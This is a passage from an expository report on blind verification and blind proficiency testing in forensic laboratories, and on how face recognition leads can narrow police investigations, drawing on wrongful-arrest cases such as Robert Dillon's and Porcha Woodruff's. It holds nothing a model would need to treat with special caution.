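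Two examiners seem to rarely make the same false identification. In the 2025 accuracy study by Hicklin and colleagues, no two did, so a blind verifier would probably have caught most of the false identifications. Blind verification would have caught a smaller share of the wrong exclusions, because examiners were more likely to share those.

### What happens when verifiers know the answer

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) found in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* that seeing somebody else's conclusions made experts more cautious. Experiments don't show expert verifiers simply approving what they are given. Sixteen of the experts had a worksheet attributed to an internationally recognised examiner and a copy of his agency's official report, 12 had a worksheet attributed to an ordinary examiner, and 15 worked blind. The novices, who were medical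 students, tended to make mistakes by following the worksheet.

This is good evidence that a famous name is not enough to make an expert see a match. It is weaker evidence about everyday verification, because the conclusions came from a stranger, whereas a verifier at work may have to tell a colleague or supervisor that he is wrong. The groups were also small.

Verifiers may be much worse at catching false exclusions than false identifications. In another experiment, verifiers who knew the first examiner's conclusion caught all nine of the false identifications they received but none of the false exclusions. This may be because a verifier can challenge an identification by pointing to a difference between the prints, but has to find a match the first examiner missed to challenge an exclusion.

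Casework gives more reason for concern. In the field study of firearms cases described earlier, reviewers disagreed more than three times as often when they worked blind. In Houston, eight of the first 40 blind verifications in firearms (20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 36%) led to a consultation, which the laboratory holds when two examiners reach different conclusions.

For comparison, *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports how often Houston's examiners disagreed on made-up test cases, most of which went through ordinary verification. From 2018 to June 2021, the laboratory documented one difference in comparison conclusions among at least 26 cases. Quality staff had deliberately made many of these cases difficult, which should have led to more disagreement than usual. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, and managers chose which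 cases to verify blind. Still, both sets of figures suggest that knowing the first examiner's conclusion suppresses disagreement.

A disagreement does not show which examiner is right, so a laboratory can't calculate its error rate from how often its examiners disagree. But if verifiers almost never disagree with the first examiner on difficult evidence, as at the FBI before the Mayfield error, a manager should suspect that verification does little to catch errors.

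### A workable procedure

The first examiner finishes the comparison and saves his conclusion so that nobody can alter it. A section or case manager then chooses the verifier and prepares her file. If the first examiner did this himself, he could pick a colleague who tends to agree with him, or reveal his answer when he handed over the prints.

The manager removes the first examiner's conclusion, notes, charts and marked-up images from the file. The manager should also remove the search ranks and scores, any case information that the first examiner should not have seen either, and the first examiner's name, because a verifier may defer to a colleague she respects. The verifier receives a clean image of the latent print and the facts she needs about the surface and development method. She marks the latent print before she opens the exemplar.

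Verifiers can also infer the first examiner's conclusion from which cases they receive, as when a laboratory verifies only identifications. After the Mayfield error, an FBI review team proposed one blind verification for each laboratory report. The first examiner would add a decoy latent and a decoy exemplar to the matching pair, and up to 10% of these packages would contain no match. The examiner would then send any other identifications in the case for ordinary verification.

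The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General supported the use of decoys but thought a verifier could recognise the blind package under this plan, because it would come first in each case and be the only one with two unmarked latents. The verifier could then take special care with it and relax afterwards. The office preferred to insert pairs from different people into a small share of all verifications, and wanted somebody other than the first examiner to choose them. It also pointed out that easy decoys would achieve little, because the verifier could immediately pick out the true pair. One of its consultants doubted that the laboratory could find enough close non-matches.

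Even with 10% non-identifications, a verifier can expect nine files in ten to contain an identification. A more even mix would make the first examiner's conclusion harder to guess but require more verifications. A laboratory with 40 identifications a month would need to add four or five other comparisons to reach 10%, and 40 to reach half. It can use real exclusions and inconclusive results, which also checks decisions that many laboratories never verify. Checking every exclusion would be impractical, since a single AFIS search can produce 20 of them.

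A laboratory that can't verify everything blind should start with identifications that depend on one latent print and a database search. The Inspector General wanted the FBI to consider a second independent verification in those cases, because the risk of error may be greatest there and the consequences especially serious. The laboratory should next verify latents that the first examiner rated as difficult before seeing a candidate. It should also mix in a random sample of exclusions and inconclusive results, so that the verifier can't tell why she received a particular case.

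Laboratories also need a rule for disagreements. In Houston, the two firearms examiners first discuss their reasons. If they still disagree, a third examiner analyzes the evidence independently. Neuman and colleagues describe a test case in which the first examiner called a comparison of two bullets inconclusive and the second identified them as coming from the same gun. They looked at the bullets together and settled on inconclusive. The same gun had fired both, but the section manager agreed that the bullets were too distorted for an identification.

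A report giving only the agreed answer would omit that one examiner had thought the evidence sufficient. It is more dangerous when a doubtful verifier gives way to a confident colleague, because the court then hears that two examiners identified the defendant. The Inspector General warned that a verifier could be "talked into" agreement, and suggested that new examiners start over after a verifier refuses to confirm a conclusion. Discussion can still be useful, since one examiner may have missed something obvious. The laboratory should therefore save both conclusions before the examiners speak, record who changed their conclusion and why, and disclose the disagreement in its report.

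Voluntary standards now cover part of this. The Houston Forensic Science Center declared in its *OSAC Registry Compliance Form* (2026) that, with some exceptions, its latent print section complied with an American standard on consultation between fingerprint examiners. In England and Wales, where the binding code requires some blind checking, a defence lawyer can ask whether the client's case was checked this way.

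### When both examiners see the same search result

Hiding the first examiner's conclusion does not make the second examiner independent of the software. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article about the Houston laboratory, describes how an examiner there who found a possible match in AFIS took a screenshot and had a colleague verify it. The police then received the name as a lead, and an examiner did a full comparison only if the investigator thought the lead worth pursuing. The colleague therefore started with one candidate, whom the software and the first examiner had already picked.

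Suppose the laboratory hides the first examiner's opinion from the second but shows both the same wrong candidate, ranked first with a score of 93. Without the rank and score, each examiner would have accepted him 10% of the time. If seeing them raises that to 20%, the chance that both accept him rises from 1% to 4%. Doubling each examiner's error rate therefore quadruples the rate at which both make the same error, and the laboratory sees only that they agree.

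Removing the rank and score from the verifier's file keeps them from influencing her, as long as she can't open the search herself. The manager can also give her several candidates from the list in random order, so she doesn't know which one her colleague chose. For face recognition, two reviewers can work from separately shuffled lists without scores.

Even when both examiners work blind, the resemblance that put the candidate on the list will affect them both. Running a second search on the same system doesn't help much, because it will probably return the same lookalike. A search result and two blind identifications should not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

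### Announced and blind tests

Accredited laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, but most of the tests are announced. They usually come from a commercial supplier, and their packaging and paperwork don't look like real casework. The *Interpol review of fingermark composition and visualization 2022-2025* describes a European project in which laboratories bought and tried the available tests for fingerprint work. The laboratories were positive about the market overall but found that the tests did not match the difficulty of real cases.

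People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* cites a study of medical laboratories by the US Centers for Disease Control. Most had perfect scores on announced tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on samples disguised as a patient's. For the announced tests, laboratories used their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis or sent the sample to another laboratory. The gap may be a different size for fingerprints, but crime laboratories have the same incentives.

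An announced proficiency test can show that an examiner is able to do the work, while a blind test shows how she performs in routine casework. A blind test also covers the rest of the process, from the clerk who logs the evidence to the database that returns the candidates.

### How Houston inserts its tests

Houston began blind testing in September 2015 with blood alcohol samples and later extended it to six disciplines. Staff know that some cases are tests but not which ones. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections makes the tests and reports directly to senior management. By 2018, the division aimed to submit tests equal to 5% of each section's casework, which meant about ten fingerprint comparison cases a month but only one firearms case.

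For a fingerprint comparison, the quality staff recruit five volunteers. They add the volunteers' prints to the regional AFIS database under invented names, with the cooperation of the sheriff's office that runs it. A volunteer then touches a smooth surface, perhaps twisting a finger to distort the print. The staff develop the print with black powder, lift it with tape and stick it to the kind of card police use. They add an invented address and a sketch of where an officer supposedly found the print.

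Each test case gets a real police case number, in sequence with other recent cases, and the name of a real officer who has agreed to take part. The quality staff tell the officer about each test so he doesn't give it away if an examiner calls. The print card goes through the police property room like any other evidence. Case managers make the tests much easier to disguise because they keep examiners and detectives apart. A supervisor usually knows which cases are tests and makes sure no examiner gets the same false name twice. The prints come from five volunteers, whom the laboratory replaces once every examiner has worked on their prints.

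Examiners still spot some of the tests. The handwriting on early toxicology forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One analyst noticed that the fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody would hold one. Another thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called the case a test, although she had never examined that gun. The laboratory's director gives a $10 coffee card to anyone who correctly reports a test and collects a dollar for a wrong guess. The quality staff use the examiners' explanations to improve later tests.

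### What the published numbers count

Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory had completed 901 cases in the programme by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. That total includes 40 blind verifications in firearms, which are not in the table. The examiners in those 40 cases knew they were taking part in a blind verification.

| Discipline | Tests completed | Spotted by staff | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
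|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Fingerprint development | 34 | 3 | 8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 11% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Digital forensics | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 | 53% |

The last column is the upper 95% confidence limit, which for *n* tests without a failure is:

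1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* tests produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by *n*. Ten perfect digital examinations are therefore consistent with a failure rate of one in four. These limits assume that the tests resemble casework, and the counts include tests that staff recognized as tests.

Staff spotted 51 of the 861 tests, or 5.9%. The true figure could be higher, because examiners may suspect a test and take extra care without reporting it. The rate varied from about one in 100 fingerprint comparisons to about one in nine drug cases.

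Houston counts a blind fingerprint case as satisfactory even if the search misses the volunteer who left the print, as long as he was not on the candidate list. This is a fair way to judge the examiner, who can't identify somebody the software has not shown her, but it hides failures of the whole system. CSAFE analysed 376 prints from 144 of Houston's blind cases, and nearly all of the missed matches it reported would count as satisfactory under this rule.

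Those failed searches accidentally tested examiners in the situation that led to the Mayfield error, where everyone on the candidate list is the wrong person. The test was easier, though, because a regional database holds fewer lookalike prints than a national one. Houston limits its fingerprint tests to property and other nonviolent crimes because examiners search prints from those cases only in the regional system, whereas the state and federal databases hold the staff's own prints under their real names.

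In blind firearms tests, an inconclusive answer counts as satisfactory if the evidence justifies it. Neuman and colleagues report no false identifications or false eliminations in 51 blind cases up to June 2021.

| What the guns had done | Comparisons | Correct definite answer | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun fired both items | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) |
| Different guns fired them | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) |

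The examiners avoided false identifications partly by declining to decide. Neuman and colleagues argue that this was often the right response, since the quality staff had included damaged bullets and pairs of guns of the same type. Forcing definite answers would probably have caused errors. But a test that clears an innocent owner's gun only a quarter of the time gives him little help. Every conclusion was the agreed view of two examiners, so the results can't show how often one examiner alone would have been wrong.

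The DNA tests had a narrower scope. Each of Houston's samples contained DNA from only one person, so the tests did not cover the choices analysts make when they interpret a mixture.

Some of the most useful results came from outside the comparison. In one digital case, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both missed that the box for fingerprint work on a drug package was ticked. In a third, an analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that should have held only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it.

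### Whether a blind test can detect bias

A perfect score on blind tests does not show that examiners are free of bias. If the paperwork contains nothing that suggests an answer, the test cannot show whether such a suggestion would sway them. If the paperwork does suggest an answer and an examiner makes a mistake, nobody can tell whether she would have made the same mistake without the suggestion.

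To measure bias, the quality staff would have to make two versions of each test, assign them to examiners at random, and compare the conclusions. Both versions would contain the same latent print and the same candidate, but one would include a detail such as a confession. Including some wrong candidates would show whether the detail led to false identifications as well as correct ones. The staff could use the same design to test the software's influence by listing the candidate tenth in one version and first in the other.

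If examiners make false identifications in 1% of tests without the detail and 3% with it, a laboratory would need roughly 1,500 tests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten tests a month, that would take more than 12 years. Counting every shift in conclusions, including shifts to inconclusive, would be more practical. If 35% of the examiners who saw the detail gave a particular answer and 20% of the others did, about 270 tests would be enough. Several laboratories together could complete that many in a year.

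A blind test can check much sooner whether the laboratory shields its examiners from biasing information. The quality staff could write "suspect confessed" on an evidence bag and see whether the words reach the examiner. In Houston, they might well reach her. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* reports that officers there often wrote notes on packaging, and that repackaging everything would have taken too much time and money. If the words reach the examiner, the laboratory has found a gap in its protection, whether or not her conclusion changed.

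### Uptake and obstacles

In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology expected blind proficiency testing to be widely used within five years, at least in large laboratories. That does not seem to have happened. Neuman and colleagues knew of few forensic laboratories that had introduced blind tests and published the results by 2022. American accreditation has required proficiency tests but has not required them to be blind, and Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) described its programme as exceeding those requirements.

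The Houston Forensic Science Center is still running its blind testing programme. The minutes in its *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) record that the programme exceeded expectations in September and October, though this is not an error rate. The laboratory has also tried to spread the method. It shared blood samples with several other laboratories for pilot projects in 2018, and Neuman (2023) described a workshop, *Blind Testing and Blind Verification in Firearms*, for examiners who wanted to start similar programmes.

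In most disciplines, blind testing costs more in staff time than in materials. Houston spent about $20 on supplies for its blind fingerprint tests in 2018, compared with $6,060 on announced ones. Toxicology was the exception, at nearly $29,000. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time employees. A small laboratory may not have a separate quality division, and if it has only two examiners, one of them may have to make the tests for the other.

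Outside agencies can also block a programme. The police have to provide case numbers and officers' names, and whoever controls a database has to accept invented records. When *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* appeared, Houston had got permission for its regional fingerprint database but had failed to get it for the state and national DNA databases. Caution is reasonable because a forgotten test record could link a real person to a crime that never happened. A database operator could reduce that risk by labelling test records in a field that examiners can't see and deleting them automatically.

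Buying blind tests from an outside supplier would save laboratories work but make the tests easier for examiners to spot. In a Dutch police trial, firearms examiners completed 779 real cases and 21 blind tests, and recognised three of the tests because a single request contained cartridge cases from more than one gun. To avoid such clues, a supplier would need to know what requests normally look like at every laboratory it served. Laboratories could instead exchange test materials and have their own staff disguise them as real cases. This would also allow laboratories to compare results on evidence from the same source.

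## How an algorithmic lead narrows an investigation

Blind tests can show how often a laboratory's answers are wrong, but a detective decides what happens to the person whose name the search returns. She can treat the name as one possibility and keep looking for the offender, or spend the rest of the investigation on that one person.

### Tunnel vision and escalation of commitment

Tunnel vision means concentrating an investigation on one suspect while discounting evidence that points elsewhere. Keith Findley and Michael Scott gave the standard account in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (2006). They traced it partly to ordinary psychology, including confirmation bias and hindsight bias (the feeling that a known outcome was always likely). They also blamed institutional pressure on police to solve cases and legal rules that make early conclusions hard to reopen.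 They argued that honest and capable detectives are prone to tunnel vision, as are the prosecutors and judges who handle the case later.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing plan because one has already invested in it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had business students allocate research money to divisions of a company. Students gave more money to a division that had done badly if they had chosen it themselves than if they had inherited someone else's choice. A detective who has told her sergeant that she has found the offender is in a similar position to the students who had made the choice themselves.

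Automation bias and tunnel vision can occur separately. A detective who accepts a face match without comparing the pictures shows automation bias, but she avoids tunnel vision if she drops the man as a suspect once his employer confirms that he was at work. Tunnel vision can start without a computer, as when a detective gets a name from an anonymous caller and then explains away every alibi. A colleague who takes over the file has the same evidence but no earlier decision to defend. Hiding a similarity score may prevent automation bias, but it won't help a detective who is already convinced of a suspect's guilt.

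### Experiments on investigators

Barbara O'Brien's *Prime Suspect* (2009) found that arguing against one's own theory reduces confirmation bias. It also tested the effect of committing to a suspect early. Lay participants read a mock police file, and some had to name a suspect partway through. Those who did were more inclined to interpret later evidence as pointing to that person and to direct further inquiries at him.

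A face match gives the detective a name at the start of an investigation, so O'Brien's result suggests that it could cause tunnel vision. But in the experiment by Lenz and colleagues, naming a suspect made no clear difference to police officers' guilt ratings, so the evidence that early naming has this effect on detectives is mixed.

In *The 'Elasticity' of Criminal Evidence*, Karl Ask, Anna Rebelius and Pär Anders Granhag (2008) gave police trainees a homicide case with a suspect, followed by a DNA result, a photograph or a witness's statement that either supported or undermined the suspicion. Trainees found the evidence less reliable when it pointed away from the suspect, and this difference was largest for the witness's statement and smallest for DNA. Ask and colleagues call evidence elastic if it leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

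A detective can easily explain away a suspect's denial or an alibi from the suspect's wife. Time-stamped records are harder to explain away than another statement, so a detective who wants to test a lead fairly should get them early.

Few experiments, if any, have given investigators a first lead from an algorithm and then tracked how they handled the rest of the case. In the closest evidence, Howard and colleagues found that a label influenced people's individual face comparisons equally whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. To test whether this holds for detectives, researchers could give them case files that differ only in whether the suspect's name came from software, a colleague or a caller, and then add an alibi. Without such a study, the main evidence comes from mistaken arrests.

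### The arrest of Robert Dillon

On November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, for the crime. Dillon sued in June 2026, setting out his allegations in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) and in a version revised that July, ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). Both give only his side, and he makes some claims "upon information and belief", meaning he believes them but can't yet prove them.

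The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the man to other agencies. Dillon believes they were phone photos of a screen playing the restaurant's video. On December 15, James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, replied with a face search result that O'Connell's notes describe as a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon believes Walters did not say how many other candidates the search returned or how they scored, and he sees no sign that O'Connell asked.

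O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was "convinced it was you". The table lists the facts that pointed away from Dillon.

| What pointed away from Dillon | What O'Connell did with it, according to Dillon |
|---|---|
| The restaurant manager called the man a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Left both facts out of the warrant application |
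| The local police had no record of any contact with Dillon | Phoned him as a suspect the same day |
| Dillon denied the crime and said he had never visited the city | Said he did not believe him, kept no record of the call and left it out of the application |
| Dillon described a scar running from his hairline to his nose | Did not compare it with the video |
| Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after | Did not follow this up and left it out of the application |

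After the match, every step Dillon describes focused on him. O'Connell searched local records for his name, phoned him, had a colleague show his photograph to the manager and requested the plate data. The manager picked Dillon's photograph, but a lineup built around a lookalike adds little evidence beyond the match that produced it.

O'Connell apparently did not pursue evidence that could have identified the man in the video. The man seems to have ordered through a phone app, so the restaurant's records might have led to a name or a payment card. A regular customer should also have appeared in older footage, perhaps more clearly. Dillon believes the police never asked for the records or the older footage.

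The case file has no entries between January 19 and July 31, 2024, when O'Connell requested a warrant. A judge signed it the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail after his arrest on August 26, and prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24.

### Bias, dishonesty and hindsight

If Dillon's account is right, O'Connell showed automation bias when he accepted the 93% so quickly, and tunnel vision when he dismissed the facts in the table. Escalation of commitment fits less well, because he seems to have done no further work on the case for six months. He deserves some credit for requesting the plate data, which could have helped Dillon, though he may have hoped only to find the cars nearby.

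Dillon alleges that O'Connell left out the favourable evidence knowingly or recklessly, which is a different explanation from bias. The warrant application would look the same whether a detective left out plate data because tunnel vision made him sincerely think it meant nothing, or dishonestly left it out because he knew a judge might think otherwise.

Hindsight can make the checks seem more decisive than they were. Plate readers miss cars, Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car, and guilty people also deny crimes. Dillon's lawyers also overreach when they treat the man's failure to return to the restaurant as inconsistent with a suspect from far away, because a visitor wouldn't have returned either.

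The facts are much stronger in combination. Suppose that O'Connell thought, after the match, that the odds were nine to one that Dillon was the man. Suppose also that the manager was 20 times less likely to describe the offender as a regular if he was Dillon than if he was somebody else, and that plate readers would have missed Dillon's car half the time. If the two facts are independent, the odds become:

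9 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 0.225

The probability is now about 18%, down from 90%. The figures are invented and leave out the manager's choice of photograph, but they show how much a detective can miss by explaining away one fact at a time. The FBI examiners made a similar mistake when they explained away the differences between Mayfield's fingerprint and the latent print.

The agencies have mostly placed responsibility elsewhere. News From The States reports that the city does not comment on pending litigation, and the city's police department has said that only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff has said he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered a face recognition match as grounds for arrest.

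The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face search system used across Florida, called the case "a people problem" and blamed the officer, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. The office said its agreement with the Jacksonville Beach police required officers to take training before using the system. Dillon's lawyer disagreed, saying in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) that training was insufficient and that no technical safeguard kept poor pictures out of searches. Dillon removed the Pinellas sheriff from the suit in July, and his revised complaint no longer identifies the system behind the match. None of these replies contradicts his account of the individual checks.

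### Angela Lipps and Jalil Richardson

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to identify Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, as a woman who had taken thousands of dollars from banks with a fake military ID. Her bank records showed she was more than 1,200 miles away at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. US Marshals arrested her in July 2025, and she stayed in jail until the case against her ended on Christmas Eve. According to A&E, she says a five-minute conversation with a detective about those records was enough to free her.

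Fargo's police chief at first said that the match was not the only evidence behind the warrant, according to FindLaw. He later apologised. He had learned only the week before that the match came from a neighbouring department's software, not the state's system, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). His interim successor told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete".

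The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had supplied Dillon's name, made a similar mistake in one of its own cases. In April 2025 a man reported that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met at a supermarket. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* describes how investigators compared surveillance footage with a photograph of Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina. His wife says an officer called him an "85% match". The buyer then picked Richardson from a photo lineup.

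Timecards later showed that Richardson had been at work, nearly 400 miles away. He spent 83 days in jail in two states before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. The sheriff's office said that face recognition had been only one part of the investigation.

In all three cases, an ordinary record pointed away from the suspect. In Dillon's case, O'Connell had the plate data more than six months before he requested a warrant, whereas the police seem to have seen Lipps's bank records and Richardson's timecards only after the arrests. Dillon's case is therefore the clearest example of tunnel vision. Automation bias or too little investigative work could equally explain the other two.

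### What known errors leave out

Nobody knows how many such arrests there have been. Lipps was at least the ninth American arrested this way, according to Tom's Hardware, but there were 15 known cases as of June, according to Dillon's complaint. Cases can take years to surface. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026, according to the ACLU. People who pleaded guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never be counted.

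The number of arrests that began with a face match is also unknown, so nobody can calculate an error rate. According to Dillon's first complaint, the Pinellas system ran more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year. If one search in 100 led to an arrest, and one in 100 of those arrests was of the wrong person, the system would lead to about ten wrongful arrests a year. If only one in 1,000 of those arrests was of the wrong person, it would lead to about one wrongful arrest a year. The handful of Florida cases known so far can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

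The many correct leads police can point to provide little evidence about tunnel vision, because when the match is right, a detective who checks nothing gets the same result as one who checks everything. The most informative cases are ones where the software was wrong and the detective noticed, but these seldom make the news because nobody was arrested.

Dillon's lawyers say the investigative pattern was materially identical in every case they list. Some of that similarity is inevitable, because a list of wrongful arrests can include only cases in which police failed to catch the error. The list still proves that such failures happen, and the individual files can show where a check might have stopped them. To measure how often detectives catch a wrong lead, a police force would have to randomly sample its searches and record what each detective checked before anyone knew the outcome.

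### Countermeasures for detectives

A rule that a match is only a lead does not specify what a detective should do next. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule. A man suing over his arrest in Florence, Kentucky, says the police there had one too, in a case described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

A written list of disconfirming checks is more specific. The detective writes it when the name arrives, and notes beforehand which results would count against the lead, so that she can't decide afterwards that an unwelcome one means nothing. For a case like Dillon's, it might look like this:

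| Question | Where to look | What would count against the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Where was he at the time? | Timecards, bank and phone records, plate readers | A record that places him elsewhere, or no trace of him nearby |
| Does he fit what witnesses said before the search? | The first statements | He lives too far away to be a regular customer |
| Does he have visible marks? | Recent photographs and the original video | A scar that the man in the video lacks |
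| Who else could it be? | Order records and older footage | Another name, or a clearer picture of a different man |

The last question matters most for keeping the investigation open, because the detective can pursue it without assuming anything about the suspect. Phone and bank records may require a court order, but an employer can often confirm a shift in one call. She should also record the checks where she finds nothing. Judging by the results from Lenz and colleagues, such a list is more likely to improve her inquiries than to change her mind about the suspect.

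A second investigator can help if she forms her own view before hearing the first one's. She should receive the original video and witness statements without the match, and propose her own lines of inquiry. In Dillon's case, she would probably have started with the order records. Because she has no earlier decision to defend, she should be less prone to escalation of commitment, though no experiment appears to have tested this with face recognition leads. A small department could ask a neighbouring force for an hour of a detective's time and reserve this review for cases where a search supplied the only suspect.

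Dillon alleges that no supervisor reviewed the match or the warrant application, and that he knows of no procedure requiring such a review. But a supervisor who had read only the application would have seen a 93% match and a confident witness, as the judge did. A supervisor needs the whole file, including the list of checks, the original picture and the other candidates from the search. She should also ask which software produced the match, since Fargo's chief did not know for months.

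Even with the whole file, she would not have known about O'Connell's call to Dillon, because he allegedly never documented it. Departments should therefore require detectives to record every contact with a suspect, including denials. If a case has been idle for months, the supervisor should have the detective complete any outstanding checks before requesting a warrant.

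## Corroborating a match before an arrest

A detective in the United States needs probable cause to arrest a suspect, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that he committed the crime. Police departments widely accept that a face match alone does not provide it, so detectives look for more evidence. Some of the evidence they usually add only confirms that the suspect looks like the offender, which is why the software returned him.

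Corroboration is independent if its result does not depend on the resemblance that produced the match. It could have counted for or against the suspect whether or not the algorithm was right. A detective can check this by asking how likely an innocent lookalike would be to produce the same result.

| Result of the follow-up | Would an innocent lookalike produce it? | Value as corroboration |
|---|---|---|
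| An officer thinks the two photographs match | Often, because the software already found them alike | Very little |
| A witness picks the suspect from a photo lineup | Often | Little |
| The suspect has an arrest record | Always, if the search used mugshots | None |
| His height, scars or tattoos fit | Sometimes | Some, if nobody used them to choose him |
| He has no alibi | Often | Little |
| Phone or bank records place him at the scene | Rarely, unless he lives or works nearby | A lot |

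A reliable timecard can clear a suspect, but the lack of an alibi is weak evidence of guilt, because many innocent people were at home alone and can't prove it. Travel records can support or contradict a match, if the detective takes them seriously. Agraz (2026) reports in *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match* that Angela Lipps sued Fargo and one of its detectives for $10 million in September 2026, alleging that investigators relied on a facial recognition match despite evidence that she was in Tennessee.

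A physical detail corroborates a match only if it played no part in choosing the candidate. If an analyst rejected every candidate without a beard, the remaining man's beard doesn't corroborate the match. His height might, because a mugshot of his face doesn't show it.

The case of Kimberlee Williams shows how investigators can mistake a second look at the photographs for corroboration. Face recognition software had suggested Williams as the suspect. A bank investigator then told a Maryland detective in a memo that comparing her arrest photos with the bank's camera stills "resulted in the identification", according to a complaint letter from the ACLU (2026). He had repeated the software's comparison by eye. Williams spent six months in jail over withdrawals in a state she had never visited, according to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*.

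### Why a lineup repeats the search

A photo lineup usually shows the witness one suspect and five fillers. It protects an innocent suspect only if he looks no more like the offender than the fillers do. That can be the case if detectives suspect him because of a motive or a tip, and a witness who guesses will then pick him about one time in six.

A face search removes the protection that fillers give an innocent suspect in a photo lineup. The software chose the candidate from perhaps millions of people because he resembles the offender, whereas an officer usually chooses the fillers because they resemble the candidate. The fillers may share his age, build and hairstyle but lack the features that led the software to select him. A witness who picks the face most like the offender's is therefore repeating the software's search on six photographs.

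Suppose a detective, before the lineup, puts the chance that her suspect is the offender at 20%. Suppose also that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. The table compares the two kinds of lineup with phone records, again using invented figures.

| Evidence | Chance if he is guilty | Chance if he is innocent | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
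| Witness picks a suspect who resembles the offender no more than the fillers do | 60% | 17% | 47% |
| Witness picks a suspect from a face search | 60% | 50% | 23% |
| Phone records place him at the scene | 80% | 1% | 95% |

The victim's choice from the second lineup barely changes the odds that the suspect is the culprit, but a judge who reads only that the victim identified the suspect can't tell which kind of lineup was used.

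Experiments by eyewitness researchers support the reasoning behind the table. In a typical one, volunteers watch a staged crime and then see a lineup that does not include the culprit. Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert on mistaken identifications, wrote that fillers who look little like the culprit make witnesses more likely to pick an innocent suspect, and that researchers have replicated this repeatedly. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed to support Porcha Woodruff's suit against a Detroit detective, quotes her report. Kovera was writing about poor fillers, but a face search that supplies an unusually good lookalike should have a similar effect, because in both cases one face stands out.

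The brief also cites work by Gary Wells and colleagues on how much the reliability of a pick depends on whether the real offender is in the lineup. If the detective in the example had started with a 50% chance that the suspect was guilty, instead of 20%, a pick from the fair lineup would have raised it to 78% instead of 47%. For this reason the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model legal principles, advises police not to hold a lineup without a substantial basis for believing that the suspect committed the crime.

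A face match may be a very poor starting point. In 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, guessed that the software used alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. If the detective starts with a 4% chance that the match is right, the witness's choice of a lookalike raises it only to about 5%, and even the phone records raise it only to 77%.

Better fillers would solve part of the problem. Like fingerprint fillers, they would have to be lookalikes from an unrelated database, not from the same candidate list. However, they would also make it harder for the witness to pick out a guilty suspect.

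### The arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff

The ACLU counts three wrongful arrests in Detroit, those of Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, in which police applied for a warrant based on a false match followed by a witness's choice from a six-photo lineup. The ACLU represented Williams, so this is an advocate's account, but it draws heavily on police records and testimony.

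Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop. A detective testified that the fillers in Williams's lineup came from "photos that we had saved, lots of photos of people". Kovera thought it highly probable that Williams resembled the thief more than any filler did. The person who picked him had seen only the shop's video, not the theft itself, so she was comparing the same images the software had already compared.

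Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in 2023 for a carjacking. The probe image showed a woman looking to one side, in a hat that hid her forehead and eyebrows. The search returned 73 candidates from a state database of more than five million arrest photos. An officer put Woodruff's 2019 photograph in a lineup with five fillers chosen by hand. After the victim picked Woodruff, the detective applied for a warrant without doing anything else to connect her to the crime.

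According to the ACLU, the detective realised her mistake the moment she saw Woodruff in custody. She could have compared Woodruff's appearance with the suspect's description before the arrest by visiting her or finding a recent photograph.

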